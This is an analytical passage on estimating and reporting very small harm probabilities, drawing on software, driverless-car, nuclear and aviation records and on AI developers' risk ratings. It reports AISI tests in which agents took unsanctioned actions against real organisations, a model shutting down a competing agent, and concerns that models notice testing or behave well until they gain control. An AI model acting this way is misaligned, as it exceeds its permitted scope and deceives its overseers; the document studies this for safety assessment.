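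Faster testing can shorten the wait for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input per hour and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 32 years. A developer with 1,000 computers could now cut that to about 12 days. Butler and Finelli didn't think faster testing would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second. It might help with slower systems, such as a grid controller that acts once an hour.

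Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible on simulated equipment. The remaining doubt is whether the software that generates the test cases is correct, and whether the *oracle*, which decides if each output was right, is correct too. For a grid controller, the test cases would come from a world model, so no test would include a fault that is missing from the model.

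They also denied setting a fixed limit on what engineers can show, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding grade of software, but also states that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

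Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from these limits. Some refuse to assign probabilities to design faults at all, because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Others argue that aircraft software can acceptably be certified without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, since nobody can demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They would rather have regulators openly set a weaker requirement, at least for a system's early years, and treat it as a political decision about acceptable risk, which seems more honest than certifying a failure rate nobody has tested.

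### What driverless cars have shown since

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the source of the figure of 275 million fatality-free miles for self-driving cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Paddock told Automotive Fleet at the time that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

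Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its figures up to March, after about 220 million miles, show 47 fewer such crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in those conditions, but it comes from the company itself, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

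The evidence about deaths is weaker. At the American fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities in 270 million miles. Even a record with no fatalities over that distance would barely be enough to show that the cars are no worse. Waymo's headline comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries. The software has changed over time, so the miles weren't all driven by the same version.

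In units closer to the grid regulator's, a car driven 12,000 miles a year at that human rate would have about 1.3 fatalities in 10,000 years. Waymo's total is equivalent to about 22,500 such years, so the fleet has driven nearly enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. To support a limit of one in a million per car-year with 95 per cent confidence, it would need 36 billion miles without a fatality. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would need about another 180 years.

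### The reactor record

Predictions about nuclear power can be compared with a longer record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the estimate implied 0.7 core melts on average. There had been one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

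If we treat Fukushima as a single accident, the probability of three or more accidents under the estimate was about 4 per cent, so the estimate narrowly fails Gillies's rule with a 5 per cent threshold. If we count the five core melts separately and treat them as independent, the probability of five or more is about 1 in 1,000. But the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all, so the second calculation overstates the evidence against the estimate.

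Analysts also disagree about which reactors to include. The 1975 study examined American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. By 2011, American plants had run for about 3,600 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. The study's estimate implies a probability of about 16 per cent for at least one melt in that time, so one melt is not surprising. But these counts leave out partial melts at several early or experimental reactors.

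Defenders of the predictions can say that operators improved their training and equipment after Three Mile Island, so the early record is weak evidence about present plants. They can also point out that many assessments covered only accidents that begin inside a plant, and so left out tsunamis. The figures may be right for the accidents they covered, but they still misled people who took them as the total probability of a core melt.

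In 2016 the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods to compare the nuclear industry's risk assessments with its accident record, and concluded that the record ruled the assessments out, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between regions and over time. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque argued in 2014 that the usual models wrongly treat accidents as independent. In their own model, which gives recent events more weight, the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year rose tenfold after Fukushima. An estimate that one accident can change so much isn't precise enough to settle the dispute over the industry's assessments.

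### Testing the parts that happen often

Blackouts are too rare to test the model on, but engineers can test it on more common events, such as line failures. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, line failures occur on about 10 per cent of the days for which it predicts a 10 per cent chance of one. A thousand such days are enough for a good test. But Theories A and B could make identical predictions about line failures and still give blackout probabilities that differ by a factor of 100,000.

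Scoring the blackout forecasts directly hardly helps, because the squared-error score barely penalises mistakes about tiny probabilities. Forecasting 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in a million adds about a millionth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting a 60 per cent chance of rain when the true chance is 50 per cent.

The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It separates the two blackout forecasts better, because if a blackout occurs, a forecaster who said 1 in a million receives 4.6 more penalty points than one who said 1 in 10,000. But if no blackout occurs, the more optimistic forecaster takes 30,000 years to gain a lead of 3 points. These differences are the logarithms of the earlier odds of 100 to 1 and 20 to 1, so the score provides no more evidence than those odds did.

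Engineers can also count *precursors*, events that could have led to a blackout but didn't. In the grid example, Theory A predicts about six failures of a single safeguard in 30,000 system-years. If engineers see six, and the other safeguard works every time, they have confirmed that the predicted rate of single failures is roughly right. But six cases can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the other safeguard fails in less than 39 per cent of them, whereas Theory A assumes 1 in 10,000. Counting precursors therefore tests the frequent steps towards a blackout but barely tests the last one, on which the bound mostly depends.

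Self-driving car companies record *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to treat these as a measure of safety. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary, so disengagements could fall while the danger rises. A company that wants a good figure also has an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of accidents.

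Engineers can look for signs that the model itself is wrong with a *posterior predictive check*, in which they use the fitted model to simulate many histories of the grid and compare them with the real one. If the real log has nine days on which both safeguards show small faults, but only one simulated history in 1,000 has more than five such days, the model has probably missed a connection between the safeguards. But engineers find only the discrepancies they look for, and checking the number of blackouts would be almost useless. Even Theory B would pass that check after 1,000 harm-free system-years, because it gives such a record a probability of 37 per cent.

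### Watching the assumptions and starting small

A developer can keep testing the world model while the controller runs. Dalrymple's founding thesis for ARIA's programme calls for checking at run time whether incoming data fit the model, especially the assumptions the safety proof depends on. If verification of the main controller fails, the system switches to a backup that performs less well but meets the safety specification in a wider range of situations.

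Suppose the assumptions fail in one year in 10,000, and a blackout would follow unless the backup took over in time. If the monitor and backup succeed in 99 per cent of cases, the probability of a blackout from this cause falls to one in a million per year. Engineers can test the 99 per cent figure by deliberately creating deviations, and 300 drills without a failure would support it with 95 per cent confidence. This is one of the few tests of a low bound that a developer could finish in weeks. The drills don't cover deviations that nobody thought to create, or faults that show no sign until both safeguards fail.

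Developers can also limit the damage while they learn by starting with a few copies and adding more as the record of safe operation grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalize this common practice as "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the probability of safe operation over a finite future period. Safe operation in each stage then supports running a longer stage or one with more copies.

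An assessor with no useful prior knowledge gives a controller that has caused no harm so far only a 50 per cent chance of running for as long again without harm. For the assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the controller can't cause a blackout at all, that chance is at least 97 per cent, as long as the years are independent. She could start with 10 system-years and double the total at each stage. After twelve doublings without harm, the controller would have passed the 39,000 harm-free system-years she needs to meet the limit.

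Much of that result comes from the 90 per cent, which the early stages don't test. Staged deployment works best when society can tolerate the first accident, as it can with a local blackout. It offers little protection against a fault that appears only when the fleet is large, or against an AI that behaves well until it controls enough of the grid to do serious damage.

### Failure rates in current AI tests

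Failures of current AI are often frequent enough to observe without 30,000 years of testing. In its cybersecurity exercise, AISI tested seven models across 122 runs and found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of them, or 8 per cent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Those cases are precursors in the sense that nuclear engineers use the term.

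The 8 per cent figure depends on the reference class. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, or 21 per cent of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3 per cent of its 35 runs. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their runs.

None of these percentages converts to an annual probability of harm. Converting a rate per run into a rate per year would require knowing how many comparable tasks a deployed system would perform. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. These conditions probably made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use. But a deployed agent might have more access to important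 systems and less supervision. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood their actions were real.

Finding no unsanctioned actions wouldn't have supported a tiny bound either. Dalrymple's thesis argues that evaluations in general can reveal safety problems but give very little confidence when they find none. If 122 independent runs had produced no unsanctioned actions, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit would have been about 2.5 per cent per run. For a controller that makes one decision an hour, the regulator's limit is about 1 in 9 billion per decision. Even if one test run were equivalent to one decision, the limit from the test would be more than 200 million times too high.

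Such a test can still refute a bound. If an agent took unsanctioned action in at most one run in a million under AISI's conditions, as a developer might claim, the chance of seeing even one such run among the 122 would be at most about 1 in 8,000.

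## Reporting tiny and imprecise harm probabilities to regulators and the public

Regulators have used limits of one in a million or lower for decades, although accident counts can seldom confirm that anyone meets them. They treat the limits as judgements or design targets and also ask for other evidence.

### Limits already in use

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges an individual's risk of death to be "broadly acceptable" if it is no more than one in a million per year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) compares this figure with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. HSE says elsewhere that its work on such limits began after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie them.

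A company's calculated risk determines how much it has to prove to HSE about its precautions, but a low number alone isn't enough. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, divides risks into three regions. A company must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the risk is broadly acceptable, the company may rely on codes and established good practice, provided that these are up to date and fit the operation.

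HSE's figure limits the risk to a person, not the probability of an accident. Suppose a blackout would kill 100 of the 10 million people on the grid. A controller that caused a blackout every ten years would then expose each person to a risk of one in a million per year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The grid regulator's limit on blackouts is 100,000 times stricter, although both limits are "one in a million per year".

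Limits on the probability of accidents that kill many people vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The limits range from 1 in 1 million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Aircraft makers work to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. This design target is based on a measured accident rate. According to European guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one serious accident caused by those systems per 10 million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily,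 that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them.

Aircraft makers show compliance by calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind it. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that the average runs over all the flights in an aircraft's life, so it can hide periods of higher risk. If a backup can fail unnoticed between inspections, the probability that it has failed grows steadily, and just before an inspection it is about twice the average.

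The rules also define the limits in words. In American law, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* calls a failure "remote" if it is not expected to happen to each aircraft of a type but may happen several times across a number of them. European guidance, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. The guidance describes the numerical ranges as "aids to engineering judgment".

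The definition in words applies to one kind of failure at a time. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 50,000 hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.05 accidents over the life of the fleet, so nobody would expect one. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of five accidents.

Aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever the failure's probability. A similar rule for grids would forbid the shared fault in Theory B, however improbable the engineers thought it was. But the rule would help only if they found the fault.

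### The reactor study's summary

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, shows how a summary can undermine a serious analysis. Its executive summary listed an American's yearly risk of death as about 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear plants. It also compared the probability of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so.

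The figures for cars and lightning came from counting deaths, while the nuclear figure came from a model of accidents that had not happened. The nuclear figure also covered only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out deaths from cancers that developed years later. Readers comparing the figures in the column had little reason to notice either difference.

The study estimated that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the group said it thought the study's error bounds were greatly understated. According to the NRC's account, the group also found the study so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning, and said that the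 study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.

In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had commended the method. He answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be correct with no way of measuring whether they were.

According to the campaign group WISE International, the review called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents" of the study and said it had lent itself to misuse. The group also quotes the NRC's conclusion that the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents was not reliable.

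The nuclear industry disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report on reviews by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. But even if the industry was right about the probabilities, the summary mixed two kinds of number. Narrow error bounds were also of little use in the summary, because its figure for early deaths would have stayed below the figure for lightning even if the early-death figure had been a thousand times higher.

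### How readers take ranges, words and tiny numbers

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested whether it does, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

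Kerr and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In an international survey of more than 10,000 people, adding a range to a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, but the ranges in such studies were modest. The highest figure from the grid's panel of assessors is about 90 times the lowest, and readers may react differently to a range that wide.

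Readers often misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines "very unlikely", for example, as a probability of less than 10 per cent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that many people who read sentences from IPCC reports gave probabilities outside the official ranges, even when they could consult the definitions. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers typically gave probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, but their estimates were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

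The IPCC's scale would not help the grid regulator in any case. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times her limit. A blackout next year falls in that category under both Theory A and Theory B.

Numbers this small also mean little to most people by themselves. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people about a chemical plant whose yearly risk of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally safe regardless of which one they saw. To tell the risks apart, people needed a good deal of context, such as descriptions of more familiar risks at several points on the scale.

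The Open University's *Communicating risk* suggests using analogies, such as describing one in a million as 30 seconds in a year. It also says that the risk of a release from a British nuclear power station killing 100 people is similar to the risk of dying from cycling 10 miles. That repeats a mistake from 1975 by comparing the calculated probability of a disaster with one person's risk on the road. The analogy with seconds is safer because it conveys only the size of the number.

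The form of a fraction also affects how large a risk seems. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* that people judge a risk of 1 in 200 to be greater than one of 5 in 1,000, although the two are equal. Sirota and colleagues (2014) confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the original studies had suggested. A developer can avoid the problem by giving every figure the same denominator. The regulator's limit is then 10 blackouts per 10 million system-years, the engineers' figure is 5, and the assessors' figures run from 1 to 100.

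### A point, a range or an upper bound

If the developer reports only the engineers' figure of 5 in 10 million, readers will probably take it for a measured rate, as readers of the reactor study could. They will also think that the controller has a comfortable margin, since 5 is half the limit of 10. They can't tell from the figure that a different assessor's would be 20 times higher.

A range shows the disagreement, but readers may wonder which values in it are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ greatly in how they think probability is distributed across a range. People who were better with numbers tended to assume that values near the middle were more likely, and adding a best estimate encouraged that assumption.

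The middle of the panel's range for the grid controller, 1 to 100 in 10 million, depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale it is about 50 in 10 million, about five times the limit. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step, it is 10 in 10 million, which equals the limit. The panel hasn't said that any value in the range is more likely than another, so a reader who picks either midpoint is guessing.

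The ends of the range are only the opinions of the most optimistic and most pessimistic assessors, though a reader may also take them as the best and worst that could happen. The true harm rate lies outside the range under either theory.

An upper bound reported alone can lead to the same mistake, because "at most 100 in 10 million" sounds like a ceiling on how often blackouts can happen. Some readers will instead treat it as the best estimate. If a rival controller's developer publishes an average, those readers will compare it with the first system's worst case. An upper bound also doesn't show whether all the assessors put the figure near 100 or one pessimist set it.

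The upper bound on the probability of harm is the most useful single figure for a regulator who grants a license only when every assessor is satisfied. But she also needs the rest of the range to tell whether a refusal reflects widespread concern among the assessors or one assessor's prior.

### A statement for the grid controller

No single format avoids all these misreadings, so the developer has to put some of the explanation next to the number. For the grid controller, it could write:

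> We assessed only the risk that the controller causes a major blackout. We put the probability at about 5 in 10 million for one copy of the current version running for one year. The regulator's limit is 10 in 10 million. Our figure is a degree of belief, not a measured rate, and it depends on how likely we thought it, before testing, that a single hidden fault could disable both safeguards. We said 1 per cent. Other competent assessors said 0.2 to 17 per cent, and the same test results lead them to figures between 1 and 100 in 10 million, so some of them conclude that the controller breaks the limit. If the fault exists, every copy has it, and each copy would cause a blackout about once in 1,000 years. Our model assumes that the safeguards cannot fail together in any other way, and it leaves out cyberattacks. These figures no longer apply if anyone changes the controller or the safeguards.

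The statement is longer than developers might like, but each part prevents a specific mistake. A buyer of 1,000 copies needs to know that the figure is for one copy and that a fault would affect all of them. The regulator can see from the prior range what to investigate, since inspecting comparable designs could show whether 0.2 or 17 per cent is nearer the truth. The last sentence stops the developer from quoting an old figure for a new version.

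If a newspaper prints only one sentence, it should probably leave the numbers out and say that the engineers think the controller meets the limit, while other experts disagree because they think a hidden fault is more likely than the engineers do. "Engineers put risk at 5 in 10 million" is more precise, but it would leave readers unaware of the dispute.

### How AI developers report risk

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish much less specific claims. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could base these on risk estimates or other criteria, but Koessler and colleagues report that companies were mostly choosing *capability thresholds*, which are based on what a model can do. For example, a company might require extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.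 Testers can measure capabilities far more reliably than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

Developers can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of the most serious harms. Signatories may give these as a percentage range or as a verbal score such as "moderate", so a developer can follow the code without publishing a number.

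Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes risk in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, meaning the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions, very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again rated the risk "very low", but higher than before the release of an earlier model called Mythos Preview, so the risk had risen by an unstated amount within the same category.

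By September, the rating was "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the rating "remains" low, as set out in the company's August risk report, so the change came before that model. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) attributes the change partly to deliberately extreme tests in which a model called Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

Readers can't tell how much the risk increased between July and September. A move from "very low" to "low" might mean a rise of 10 per cent or a factor of a hundred. The harm being rated also changed, from "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable in the July card to catastrophic harm from misalignment in the September card. Catastrophes are presumably rarer than significant harms, so the change in wording may hide part of the increase.

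Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains in detail why it considers undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion can reasonably be stronger than any one of these claims, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. It is hard to check whether the stronger conclusion is justified when the report expresses the strength of each claim in words rather than numbers.

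Outsiders have begun to review these ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* is more critical of an earlier "very low" rating, arguing that the reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence, partly because models may notice when someone is testing them.

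### Whether to require numbers

A dispute about the pace of AI research shows how numbers can clarify a disagreement. One of Anthropic's tests for a dangerous level of automation is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to the company's decision that a later model hadn't crossed its threshold, and he calls the ratings of risk themselves ultimately "a function of vibes". The speedup estimate, though, can be compared directly with the test.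 A factor of 1.9 is just short of a doubling and a factor of 3 is well above it, so the argument is about evidence.

Numbers also make it possible to add risks together. If ten models each pose a "very low" risk, that label isn't enough to work out whether their combined risk is low or high. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same units could also help society avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one.

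Their main argument against relying on such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents, and experts don't have a good understanding of why the systems fail. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and a calculation can make a convenient guess look rigorous. For example, the grid developer could meet its limit just by lowering one prior weight.

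To make such manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors handle different steps of the estimate. One group might judge whether the shared fault exists and another how often it would cause a blackout. This helps as long as someone checks how the steps fit together. If one group estimated how often each safeguard fails and another squared the result, both could work honestly and still miss the shared fault.

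Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should for now inform decisions without settling them, and should mainly help companies decide where to set capability thresholds. Regulators could also require estimates to inform their decisions without settling them, reported with the range of assessments and the main assumption. Even a very wide range would be worth publishing. If a developer can't tell whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, the public should be told that in numbers, because the word "low" could describe either probability.
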